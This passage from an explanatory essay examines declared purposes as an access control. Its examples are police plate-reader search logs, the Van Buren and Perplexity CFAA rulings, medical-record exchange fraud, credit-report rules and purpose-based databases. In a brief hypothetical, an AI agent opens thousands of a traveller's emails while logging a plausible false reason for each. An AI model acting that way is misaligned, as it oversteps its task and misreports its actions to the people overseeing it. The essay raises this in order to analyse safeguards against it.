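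If the traveller tells her calendar agent that she now wants to travel in June, however, that agent can pass the change on, but it cannot pass on more authority than she gave it. The record must trace the change back through every agent to her original message. Otherwise, the assistant has only the other agent's claim that she changed her mind. A British company can sometimes accept a public body's word that it needs someone's data, but the company knows which body is asking and can hold it to its answer. The assistant has neither assurance when an unfamiliar agent claims to speak for the traveller, so it should ask her.

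## Stated reasons for police number-plate searches

A privacy notice usually declares one purpose for a whole service, but police officers in the United States must give a reason each time they search Flock Safety's network of roadside cameras. The network is therefore a large natural test of declaring a purpose at each access, and enough of its logs have become public to see how the declarations worked.

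Flock, an Atlanta company, makes automated licence plate readers, which are cameras that photograph every passing vehicle and record its plate, make and colour, along with the time and place. In August 2026 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the network had about 120,000 cameras and more than 7,000 client organisations. A police department owns the data from its cameras and can share it with one neighbouring department, every department in its state, or a national pool. An officer can therefore search records from cameras in thousands of places at once, usually without a warrant.

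In Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), chief executive Garrett Langley said that officers must enter a reason for every search, and that Flock would keep both permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras the search covered. He left each agency to decide how its officers should fill in the field. He described no check on whether the reason was true, so the purpose was self-asserted.

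### What officers entered

Many officers entered reasons that were of almost no use. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) describes the search logs of Norfolk, Virginia. Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is a public interest law firm that is challenging the cameras there in court. Three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

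A supervisor who reads "inv" cannot tell whether the officer was conducting a real investigation or looking up his ex-wife. A short entry may still be true, since an officer who typed "stolen" may well have been looking for a stolen car.

Other officers openly stated purposes that the law or the cameras' owners had forbidden. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* drew on logs that researchers had obtained from police in Danville, Illinois. It counted more than 4,000 statewide or nationwide searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. The stated reasons included "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" (ERO is the branch of ICE that carries out deportations).

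Illinois prohibits out-of-state agencies from searching its camera data for immigration offences. Since January 2024 Flock had required those agencies to attest that they would comply. Langley acknowledged that some had still given forbidden reasons and got Illinois data, so the software had recorded the forbidden purpose and released the data. In Dayton, Ohio, more than 140 agencies likewise made immigration-related searches over several years despite a city policy against them, according to the Institute for Justice.

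In May 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, looked at more mundane searches, saying only that it had analysed "millions". For an earlier study of protest-related searches, Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses* gives a total of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies, which indicates how large these logs are.

In Buford, Georgia, school police ran more than 375 number-plate searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether pupils' families lived in the district. They entered "school residency verification" or "RV" as the reason. These checks made up over half of all their searches, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks across the country. EFF also named five agencies that together logged 22 searches for employment or job applicants' background checks, and counted 26 agencies that ran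 searches because of noise complaints.

Buford's school district defended its searches as a way to prevent residency fraud. Its officers truthfully stated a purpose that had little to do with solving serious crime, and the system accepted it. In Ridgeland, Mississippi, the police chief had told the press that the new cameras helped with cases from theft to violent crime, but his department later logged searches in all three of EFF's categories. This is purpose creep, and officers declared it openly in the reason they gave for each search.

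Even a specific entry can be misleading. When EFF asked about a search labelled "Employment Background" in Davidson, North Carolina, the police chief called the label a poor choice of words. He said the search concerned a possible breach of a protective order that a background check had turned up.

The purpose of the best-known search remains in dispute. A sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 cameras and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Langley says that the woman's family feared she was hurt and that deputies were looking for a missing person. The Institute for Justice says that the deputies were acting at her abusive partner's request. The deputy's stated reason is consistent with both accounts.

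### From free text to a menu

The stated reason for a search first affected its results in June 2025, when Flock introduced a filter for cameras in Illinois that looked for terms indicating a forbidden purpose. According to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, the system does not query an agency's data if the search contains a blocked keyword. By October, Flock was using such filters for immigration and reproductive healthcare in states whose law forbids those searches, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

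The filter was an enforcement point, but it stopped only officers who were honest or careless. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) reports that officers quickly learned to enter "investigation" or even "hehehe" instead. Flock also kept no log of blocked searches, according to *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), a post on HaveIBeenFlocked, a website that publishes search logs and campaigns against the company. An officer could therefore try a second reason without leaving a record of the first.

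The filter probably also made the logs less informative, because it gave officers a reason to call immigration searches something else. Before June 2025, anyone could find such searches by looking for the word "immigration".

In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an "offense type" from a menu before each search. In *Offense Type Dropdown*, a post on the company's blog, Thomas (2025) promised clearer oversight without adding friction to officers' work. Flock based the options on the categories that American police use to report crimes to the FBI. HaveIBeenFlocked noted that the old free-text reason had become optional and that the menu included "City Planning/Traffic Analysis", which is not an offence.

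A menu of reasons prevents officers from entering "la la la la" and lets an auditor count searches by category. It also lets software apply a rule such as "stolen cars but not immigration", which it could not do reliably with free text. The ACLU objects that the menu gives officers a list of acceptable purposes to pick from, whether or not their choice is accurate. Susie O'Hara, a city council member in Santa Cruz, California, worried that an officer making an immigration search would choose a more "palatable" option. The city ended its contract in January 2026.

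Neither critic gives evidence of how often officers choose a false category. The menu makes this hard to measure because a false choice looks the same as a true one.

In August 2026, Flock extended the menu's role by letting agencies choose the types of investigation for which others may search their data (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Langley says cities can block outside searches tied to immigration, according to Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026). But The Record found it unclear what would prevent an officer from lying about the reason for a search.

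By the end of 2026 officers must also enter a case code for every search, according to WSB-TV. This could be a stronger check, since a case file exists independently of the search. But an officer could invent a code unless software compared it with the department's records. In 2025 Flock described the case number as a free-text field, and van Pelt mentions that somebody had pasted an entire report on a fatal hit-and-run into it.

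A computer, like a police officer, can assert a purpose without proving it, whether it sends another computer a purpose code or writes a purpose into its own token. An AI agent could make the reason field even less useful. The officer who typed "la la la la" at least revealed that nobody was reading the entries. A language model can write a specific, plausible reason for every request with very little computation, whether or not it matches what the agent is doing. For example, the Lisbon assistant could open four thousand messages and log each one as "checking for accommodation in Lisbon".

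### Fewer details in shared logs

Flock shortened its search logs in the same month it introduced the menu. In an email to customers on 9 December, Colwell (2025) announced that when outsiders searched an agency's cameras, the agency would now see the searching agency's name, the date, the offence type and an identifier for the search. It would no longer see the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or the free-text reason. Colwell said this would protect active investigations and officers' safety. Flock Safety's *Policy Pulse* also told agencies that they could remove search reasons and case numbers from the logs they release to the public.

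HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* shows that the company was reacting to a website that had begun to compile searches from released logs. The company's concern had some basis, because a published plate number could warn a suspect that police were looking for him. But six months earlier Langley had promised every agency a permanent record of each search of its cameras, including the reason, and van Pelt accuses him of breaking that promise.

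The change also made it harder for a city to check whether outside departments were following its rules. The city can still see that a department chose "fraud" as the reason for a search, but not whose car the officer looked for or how many times he had already searched for it.

Such details had exposed an officer in Joplin, Missouri. According to The Drive's *Cops Are Already Using License Plate Readers to Stalk People*, he made 542 searches over ten months, labelled them "test", and used them to follow his wife's car and one other vehicle. A residents' group pieced together the timeline from logs on HaveIBeenFlocked and reported him. Shared logs in the new format would not have given the residents enough detail to piece together that timeline.

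### Whether sharing is a local decision

Langley generally answers complaints about immigration searches by saying that "it is a local decision". Some communities want their police to help federal officers and others forbid it, and he argues that elected officials should choose. He has a fair point about who should set the purposes of searches, because a private company has no mandate to decide what police may investigate.

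Flock's case for leaving decisions to its customers is less convincing about enforcement. A city can decide which agencies to share with, but after that it depends on the reasons their officers enter. Several California cities learned only afterwards that their data had gone into the national network, although state law bars them from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. Langley later admitted that Flock had not created separate permissions for federal users to ensure they complied with local rules. Flock also shortened its customers' shared logs on its own initiative, which does not fit well with that position.

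Flagstaff, Arizona, tried limits that did not depend on the stated reason for a search. Its police left the national and state pools, shared data with only two local agencies, and kept records for 14 days instead of 30. Residents still distrusted the company, and the council voted to end the contract.

### Who caught the officers

A strong argument for the logs is that they helped to catch officers who misused the databases. By August 2026 the *Washington Post* had found more than 50 cases of officers searching plate databases for unauthorised purposes, often to follow wives, girlfriends or exes. Langley told the Inquirer that these cases showed the value of recording every search so that a department's leaders could examine it.

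Flock has also added software that checks the logs, which it announced in April 2026 (Augusta CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). The tool alerts a department to searches that look unusual compared with its normal use (Croft, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*, 2026). In Georgia, audits of this kind contributed to dozens of arrests, resignations and suspensions. Savannah's police department fired six employees, and the mayor said that "the safeguards worked".

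The tool can catch an officer who enters a false reason because it examines the searches as well as the reasons given for them. Hundreds of searches for one plate stand out whatever reason the officer gives. The tool would probably miss a single improper search, such as one an officer ran for a bribe, because it would not stand out. It might also miss a purpose that a whole department has adopted. In Buford, where most searches were residency checks, another residency check would have looked normal.

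The ACLU points out that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. Nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so nobody can say whether the tool catches 5% of them or 95%.

The Institute for Justice has the fullest list of known cases, with 197 incidents by September 2026. About 30 of these were errors such as misread plates. The Institute's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) reviews the dozens of cases in which officers tracked people they were romantically interested in, and concludes that internal investigations first discovered only a few of them. Most came to light because victims went to the police, typically to report stalking more broadly. In Milwaukee, the victims learned about the searches by looking up their own plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.

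The individual entries in that review are split more evenly by how the case began, at least from mid-2025. Most entries omit this information. Among the rest, departments' own audits or investigators found about seven cases, reporters prompted about five, and victims' complaints led to another five. Departments found several of their cases after Flock launched its tool, so they are probably getting better at finding misuse themselves.

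Detection often came very late. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse an officer of running more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. An officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car over 700 times in 22 months. If the allegations are true, having to fill in the reason field repeatedly did not stop either officer.

Requiring a stated reason did not prevent misuse. The search log was more useful for detecting it, though often only after a victim or reporter had raised the alarm. Nearly all the officers in the Institute's romantic cases lost their jobs and faced criminal charges, but EFF reports nothing comparable for departments that used the cameras for residency or job checks. Its inquiry in Delhi Township, Ohio, led only to a promise to document such searches differently.

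Missouri has since required police departments to check the purposes their officers declare. Under rules that took effect on 30 September 2026, officers must state a "legitimate purpose", and departments must audit searches every month and delete records unconnected to an active investigation within 30 days (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*). Judging by the Georgia cases, the monthly audits will matter more than the wording of the purpose.

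### Van Buren and the sold plate search

An officer who runs a plate search for a forbidden purpose breaks his department's rules but may not break the main federal law against hacking. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which concerned a plate search in a state police database.

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and took the recording to the sheriff's office. In an FBI sting, Albo then offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up the number plate of a woman he claimed to have met at a strip club, saying he wanted to make sure she was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car using his valid credentials, although his training had taught him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the Computer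 Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

The CFAA punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, which it defines as using authorised access to obtain information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Both sides agreed that Van Buren was entitled to obtain plate records from the database, but disagreed about whether a bad purpose took that entitlement away.

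The government argued that the word "so" referred to any explicit limit on the circumstances in which a person may obtain the information. On its reading, an employee could lawfully open a folder in the morning to prepare for a meeting, but commit a crime by opening it again in the afternoon to help write a CV to send to a competitor. Van Buren argued that "so" referred only to obtaining the information through a computer he was allowed to use. On his reading, if the employee could open the folder, the reason for opening it made no difference.

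The Court agreed with Van Buren and reversed his conviction. It adopted a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it, such as a file or database. The Act's history supported this reading, because the 1984 version had covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", and Congress later removed the reference to purpose. The Act's definitions of damage and loss also supported it, because they concern technical harm, such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search had not harmed the database.

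The Court was also concerned about the effects of the government's reading. Employers often allow staff to use work computers only for business, so under that reading an employee who read the news on one could be committing a crime. Liability would also depend on how an employer phrased its policy. If one police department forbade officers to use a database for personal purposes, and another forbade them to use information from it for personal purposes, the same search would be a federal crime only in the first department.

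Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, thought a person is entitled to something only when proper grounds exist. He gave the example of a valet, who may take a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride. Most people would understand access granted for a purpose in much the same way. The majority conceded that the government might have had a point if the phrase "exceeds authorized access" had stood alone, but held that the Act's definition took priority over ordinary usage.

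The Court was interpreting one statute and did not hold that purpose limits are unenforceable in general. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or limits in contracts and policies can too. A designer can also turn a purpose into a gate, as Flock's keyword filter crudely does. If the filter refuses an officer who enters "immigration" and then lets him in when he enters "hehehe", *Van Buren* does not settle whether he evaded a closed gate, as a prosecutor might say, or went through an open one, as his lawyer would reply.

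### Liability under other laws

State law can make a search a crime because of its purpose, even where the CFAA does not. Prosecutors in Georgia have charged officers with misuse of a licence plate reader system, an offence aimed specifically at such searches. They have also brought charges such as stalking, computer invasion of privacy and violation of an officer's oath. The Texas indictment in the Lufkin case contains 100 felony counts and alleges that the officer searched for a "nongovernmental purpose".

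Other states' laws have gaps. A police officer in San Jose, California, searched for a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence, and told the cousin where she was. The department fired him, but Lartey reports that prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because California's law on unauthorised searches does not currently cover plate-reader data. The penalty for violating a declared purpose can therefore be prison in one state and only dismissal in another, even when officers use the same software and choose the purpose from the same menu.

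### The first appeal ruling on an AI agent

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied the CFAA to an AI agent in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents.

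Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's password-protected Amazon account when the user asks it to. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts Amazon's complaint that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. In March a district court had issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's favour because it thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, regardless of what users had permitted.

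The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction, holding that Perplexity did not itself access Amazon's computers through the assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) identifies the central question as whether the law can attribute an agent's actions to its developer as "access". ZwillGen explains that, in *Van Buren*'s terms, the result depended on who went through the gate, not on whether it was open. The judges relied heavily on *Van Buren*'s narrow reading of the Act, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, but they left open whether more autonomous systems could change the outcome.

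In the Perplexity case, the assistant was doing the shopping that users had requested, so the case did not test an agent that had strayed from its purpose. Suppose instead that the company behind the Lisbon assistant used its access to the traveller's mailbox to profile her family. *Van Buren* suggests that this bad purpose alone would not violate the CFAA if the mailbox was open to the assistant. The company might also cite the Perplexity ruling to argue that the traveller, not the company, had accessed the mail server, but that argument would be weaker than Perplexity's because the company would be acting for itself, not on her instructions. She would probably do better with a deception claim like the one the FTC brought against Twitter.

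## Purpose codes for medical records and credit reports

Flock's menu of offence types is a closed list, meaning that requesters must choose from a fixed set of purposes. American hospitals and lenders have used such lists for longer. Because requesters cannot write their own purposes, a closed list avoids the drafting problem behind "improving users' experience". Software can also apply a different rule to each entry. But a requester can still pick a false entry, and the rules for medical records and credit reports deal with that risk very differently.

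### How a request for medical records travels

Two national networks let American hospitals and clinics fetch each other's records. Private organisations created one of them, Carequality. Congress created the other, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). Suppose a man from Ohio collapses on holiday in Florida:

1. The Florida hospital's software sends a query with basic details such as his name and address. It attaches the hospital's identity and a standard code for the purpose, in this case treatment.
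2. The query passes through the company that connects the hospital to the network. Carequality calls such a company an implementer.
3. Software at the man's hospital in Ohio confirms that the request comes from an organisation in the network's directory, reads the code and looks for a matching patient.
4. If it finds him, it sends his records back without anyone in Ohio looking at the request.

The Ohio hospital has to trust the implementer, which vets organisations before connecting them and is supposed to monitor them afterwards. The health data specialist Keeler explains in *Epic v. Health Gorilla* that once an organisation is in the directory, the others must release records when it requests them for treatment. They may refuse requests for most other purposes.

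There are good reasons for the automatic answer. A doctor treating an unconscious man cannot wait for a records office to open. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's lawsuit against Health Gorilla raises broader issues* reports that Carequality says it supports the exchange of 1.2 billion documents a month. That is roughly 450 a second, far too many for people to review. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, also lets providers share records for treatment without the patient's authorisation, and exempts treatment requests from its usual rule that a provider should disclose only the minimum necessary.

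Treatment is therefore the most valuable code on the list. Anyone who wants records quickly, in bulk and without each patient's signature has a reason to choose it.

### Epic's allegations against Health Gorilla

Epic, the leading American supplier of electronic health record software, sued Health Gorilla and several of its customers in a California federal court in January 2026. Three health systems and a health technology provider joined the suit. Health Gorilla connects organisations to both networks and competes with Epic as an implementer.

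Epic (2026) alleges that Health Gorilla enabled other companies to improperly obtain and profit from nearly 300,000 patient records held by Epic's customers. According to the complaint, the companies claimed to be treating the patients but marketed the records to lawyers seeking people with particular diagnoses to join mass lawsuits. The complaint also describes shell companies, fictitious websites and sham provider identification numbers. Epic argues that Health Gorilla knew what its customers were doing or ignored clear signs of it.

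Health Gorilla (2026) calls the allegations unfounded and misleading. In February it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the networks' contracts require members to use an internal dispute process before they sue, and that the fraud claims need proof of actual knowledge. It said Epic had at most accused it of not being suspicious enough. Fierce Healthcare's *Health Gorilla urges court to toss lawsuit filed by Epic, health systems* quotes Epic's reply that Health Gorilla had a duty to "know why it [the patient data] was being taken".

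Health Gorilla also accuses Epic of using the lawsuit to deter competitors. Epic has a commercial interest in who can access its customers' records, and another data company, Particle Health, is suing it over alleged monopolistic conduct. That is a reason to read Epic's complaint carefully, but it doesn't make the complaint false.

### GuardDog's admissions

One defendant, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted in March 2026 that it had planned to provide care for chronic illness but that this "did not happen". Instead, for as long as it existed, it requested and summarised medical records and gave them to law firms. Healthcare Innovation's *In Stipulated Judgment, GuardDog Telehealth Admits Providing Patient Records to Law Firms* (2026) reports that it obtained the records "by asserting a treatment purpose".

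The court entered a permanent injunction on 20 March. According to Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog* (2026), GuardDog may never again request records through either network, had a week to delete those it had obtained, and may not use them or pass them on.

The judgment rests on an agreement between GuardDog and the plaintiffs, so no court tested the admissions at trial. GuardDog also said that it had believed its requests were allowed and that Health Gorilla was aware of its business. Health Gorilla denies that GuardDog ever told it about any use other than treatment. TechTarget's *Epic v. Health Gorilla* recounts that the two companies issued a joint press release days later, in which GuardDog's co-owner said that the patients had signed authorisations, that GuardDog's services were for treatment, and that it had always told Health Gorilla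 so.

Her claim that the services were for treatment is hard to reconcile with the admission that the planned care never happened. But the claim does show how broadly "treatment" can be interpreted, since someone who summarises a patient's records can say that a doctor might find the summary useful. If the patients did authorise the release of their records to lawyers, GuardDog could have requested the records on that basis, but it would not have received an automatic answer.

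As Keeler notes, the admissions do not bind the other defendants, and GuardDog paid no damages. Bloomberg Law's *Guard Dog Telehealth Barred From Carequality System Access* (2026) reports that the claims against the others continue.

### What the courts have decided

By June 2026, Epic had dropped its claims against another defendant, SelfRx, which it had accused of retrieving more than 100,000 records. SelfRx said it did not know who had taken them, according to *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* (Olsen, 2026). If that is right, the requests carried a false identity as well as a purpose that nobody had checked.

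Health Gorilla and three other defendants were still seeking dismissal in April, according to MLex's *Health Gorilla, others push for dismissal of US case over health records* (2026). The Sequoia Project's case summary, *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*, lists the suit as pending.

The latest ruling, from 7 August 2026, concerns where the litigation will take place. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2026) brought nine of the patients' class actions together before one judge in Florida. The panel intends to send Epic's suit there too, although the parties may object. The panel decides only which court hears a case, so the order's statement that "Health Gorilla's conduct led to all the alleged breaches" is not a finding of fault. The same order leaves open what Health Gorilla knew and when.

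### How the requests came to look suspicious

Honest and dishonest requesters send the same purpose code, so the code could not have exposed the requests. Epic became suspicious because of the pattern of traffic. It alleges that RavillaMed, a company offering care for chronic conditions, took more than 17,000 records from Epic's customers in August 2025 and another 10,000 in October, but sent back far fewer. A clinic that treats patients normally produces new records about them, which other clinics can then request.

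RavillaMed did return some documents. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Epic Sues Health Information Exchange Network Alleging Improper Record Access*, Epic calls them "clinical camouflage" because they showed no sign that a clinician had treated anyone and repeated diagnoses that often feature in lawsuits. If Epic is right, RavillaMed worked out which signs of treatment others would look for and faked them. The fraud would also be dangerous, since a doctor might rely on a junk document.

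Traffic patterns can also make legitimate use look suspicious. A specialist who gives second opinions, for example, might read many records and return few. Such a pattern justifies asking questions, but only someone with access to the patients or the clinic's own files can answer them.

The networks and their members responded mainly by acting against companies:

- Carequality banned Integritort, a former customer of Particle Health, in October 2024, according to the complaint. It also imposed a corrective action plan on Particle. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit*, that a judge had called the plan "entirely reasonable".
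- Health Gorilla says it suspended the connections that Epic had complained about and began an investigation.
- The federal office for health information technology has introduced new oversight of TEFCA, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*.

The people behind a banned company can start a new one, so a ban works only if whoever vets the next applicant recognises them. Epic alleges that Integritort's former chief executive co-founded Mammoth, which then began fetching records through Health Gorilla.

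Critics disagree about the remedy. Don Rucker, a former head of the federal health technology office, thinks the case shows the limits of access based on permitted purposes. He would require a signed agreement and permission from the patient, the insurer or the provider. The National Law Review's *Interoperability Meets Litigation* (2026), written from defence lawyers' viewpoint, warns against turning every dispute over the meaning of "treatment" into a fraud case and against making private technology companies enforce the law. The warning about fraud is fair for borderline cases, such as a clinic that treats patients and also recruits them for drug trials. The warning about enforcement is less persuasive for implementers, because the networks already depend on them to vet requesters and nobody else in the exchange has that job.

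### The permitted purposes for credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 governs consumer reporting agencies, including the large credit bureaus. An agency may release a report on someone only for a purpose listed in the Act:

- a court order or a federal grand jury subpoena
- the written instructions of the person the report describes
- lending to that person, or reviewing or collecting on their account
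- employment
- insurance underwriting
- deciding on a licence or government benefit, where the law requires the authority to consider the applicant's finances
- valuing an existing debt or assessing its risk
- another legitimate business need, in a transaction that the person started or to review their account
- a few narrow government uses, such as setting child support

The entry for legitimate business needs shows how a closed list can become open-ended. It originally covered any business transaction involving the person. Congress narrowed it in 1996, and it now applies only if the person started the transaction or has an account with the company. The Act also makes an exception for marketing, which lets lenders and insurers obtain limited information to make firm offers to people who never applied, unless those people opt out.

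Anyone who wants reports must identify themselves, certify their purpose and certify that they will use the reports for nothing else. Before supplying a new customer, the agency must make a reasonable effort to verify the customer's identity and certified uses. It must refuse if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the customer will use a report for an unlisted purpose. A company that buys reports to resell them must tell the agency the final user's identity and purpose.

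A certification can be general, so a bank may certify once that it will request reports only for lending and then request thousands. The agency does not have to investigate each request.

People can sue agencies and users. If the breach was negligent, they can recover their actual losses. If it was wilful, a court can award between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss, as well as punitive damages and legal fees. Knowingly obtaining a report under false pretences is also a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

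The Supreme Court limited these suits in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), holding that plaintiffs in federal court need a concrete injury, not just a breach of the Act. TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The 1,853 whose reports had gone to other companies could sue over the error, but the rest could not. Someone whose report went to a fraudster is closer to those who could sue, because the agency sent the information to an outsider.

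### ChoicePoint and its false customers

ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, sold reports to businesses that had certified a lawful purpose. In 2005 it disclosed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained personal information. The number of people affected eventually exceeded 163,000, and the FTC linked the breach to at least 800 cases of identity theft.

According to the FTC, ChoicePoint approved the applications despite obvious warning signs. Some applicants gave commercial mail drops as business addresses, and some used public fax machines to send applications for several supposedly separate companies. The FTC also alleged that ChoicePoint had failed to tighten its checks after law enforcement subpoenas alerted it to fraud as early as 2001.

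In January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate consumers. The total was about $92 per person affected. The settlement also required the company to visit some customers' premises and audit how customers used the reports, which went beyond checking their applications.

Monitoring can fail as well. In 2008 ChoicePoint switched off a tool that monitored one of its databases for unusual access, and did not notice for four months that it was off. An intruder searched the database for 30 days during that time. The company paid another $275,000 in 2009.

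A more recent case concerned whether the closed list applied at all. TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate sold background reports online and maintained that they were not consumer reporting agencies. In 2023 the FTC alleged that they were, because they had promoted the reports for screening employees and tenants, and that they had violated the Act. The companies agreed to pay $5.8 million. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares responsibility for the Act, proposed a rule that would have brought many more data brokers under it, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Enforcement therefore still depends heavily on whether a company meets the Act's definitions.

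A permitted purpose can cover a use that people never expected. Insurance underwriting is on the list of permitted purposes, so the list did not stop insurers from obtaining reports based on driving data that General Motors had sold. The drivers complained about how their data had entered the system.

### Who checks, who pays and who looks afterwards

Both systems check a requester mainly when it joins, then repeatedly accept the purpose it states. Under the FCRA, the agency that holds the data must do the checking and is liable if it checks carelessly. In the medical networks, the hospital that holds the records relies on an implementer to check requesters, and the implementer makes its money by connecting customers. Credit bureaus also profit from new customers, and ChoicePoint's checks failed despite its legal duty. Making the data holder responsible therefore doesn't guarantee that the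 checks will work, but it does establish in advance who is accountable if they fail.

In the Health Gorilla litigation, nobody yet knows who will pay. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, so they are relying on claims such as negligence and breach of an implied contract. Some are suing hospitals that answered the requests, as well as Epic. Epic and its fellow plaintiffs say they have had to pay to investigate the transfers. GuardDog admitted its conduct and gave up its access and its records, but paid no money.

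People can also detect misuse of a credit report more easily than misuse of a medical record. They can ask an agency who obtained their report in the past year, or in the past two years if the purpose was employment. A lender that rejects someone because of a report must tell them and name the agency. HIPAA lets patients ask for a list of disclosures, but providers may leave out those made for treatment. A false treatment code can therefore both get a record released and keep the disclosure off the patient's list.

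Neither law requires anyone to routinely track the data after release. A customer buying a credit report certifies that it will use the report only for the stated purpose, but the agency may never find out whether it did. ChoicePoint had to audit its customers' use of reports only because of its settlement.

### A purpose code for the Lisbon assistant

The traveller's mail service could accept requests that AI assistants label with standard codes such as "travel", "bills" and "appointments". This would make requests easy to sort, and the service could deny requests labelled "travel" access to folders of medical letters. But the code "travel" would be as broad as the declaration "arrange travel".

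If the service copied only the medical networks, it would check that the request came from an approved company and then answer automatically. It would release the sister's email under the "travel" code whether the company wanted to arrange a place to stay or sell the family a loan.

Rules modelled on the FCRA would help by requiring the mail service to investigate the company before connecting it, and requiring the company to certify that it would use messages only for the stated purpose. The traveller could see which company had opened her messages and under which code. If the company's assistant passed details to a hotel's agent, it would have to name the hotel and the hotel's purpose. The traveller could also sue without proving that she had lost money, at least if a court accepted that the misuse had injured her.

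Certifying companies on admission would still bind them more than their assistants, and would do little about errors in single requests. An honest company could pass every check, and its assistant could still misunderstand the task and open four thousand messages under the "travel" code.

The traveller's mail service can usually ask her whether she is planning a trip, whereas the hospital in Ohio could not ask an unconscious man whether he was receiving treatment in Florida. Few bookings are so urgent that the service must release her mail before she replies. Her confirmation would resemble the written instructions on the FCRA's list, and the service could verify it without relying on the assistant's own claim.

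Her sister is harder to protect. The FCRA gives rights to the person a report describes, no matter who requested it, and a similar rule could let the sister sue if the company misused her email. But the record of who opened the message would be in the traveller's account, so the sister would probably learn of the misuse only if somebody told her.

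## Whether software can test what an action is for

The software in the medical networks reads a purpose code and releases the record, whether or not anyone in Florida is treating the patient. Since 2002, computer scientists have looked for ways to test a purpose more thoroughly by comparing it with permissions stored alongside the data, auditing what people did, or tracking the data after release.

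### Purposes attached to data

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed that a database should be responsible for keeping its contents private, much as doctors are under the Hippocratic oath. Its example is an online bookseller with two customers. Alice lets the shop use her details only for her purchase, while Bob also lets it use his to recommend books. The database stores these choices with their records, and every query has to name a purpose. A query for "recommendations" returns Bob's orders but not Alice's.

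The database also lists which staff may see which details for each purpose. Customer service may look up names and email addresses when the purpose is "purchase", but not card numbers. If Mallory, a dishonest employee in that department, tries to look up card numbers, the database rejects the query.

Mallory then asks for the email address of every registered customer and labels the query "purchase". The query passes both checks, because his department regularly uses email addresses to answer questions about orders. Only a further component, which compares each query with the department's usual ones, would flag it. Customer service might normally look up only unfinished orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day. The component compares queries before the database returns any results, so the shop could still withhold them. But if Mallory took 50 addresses a day from unfinished orders, the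 component would probably not flag his queries.

*Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2004) sets out exact rules for comparing purposes. A company arranges its purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the top and administration, purchase, shipping and marketing below it. Administration divides into profiling and analysis, and marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing. Each piece of data has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones.

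Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree. Prohibiting a purpose rules out everything below it and everything above it. The upward rule is needed because someone who asks for data for "marketing" in general might use them for third-party marketing. If a customer has prohibited only that, the requester has to ask for "direct marketing" instead. In symbols, the database grants a request for purpose q only if

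q ∈ A* and q ∉ P*

where A* contains the allowed purposes and everything below them, and P* contains the prohibited purposes and everything below or above them.

Suppose an employee submits the query `SELECT name, income FROM customer FOR marketing`. The first part is ordinary database language, and Byun and colleagues added the last two words. The table applies the rules to three customers from their paper and shows what happens if the employee changes the final word.

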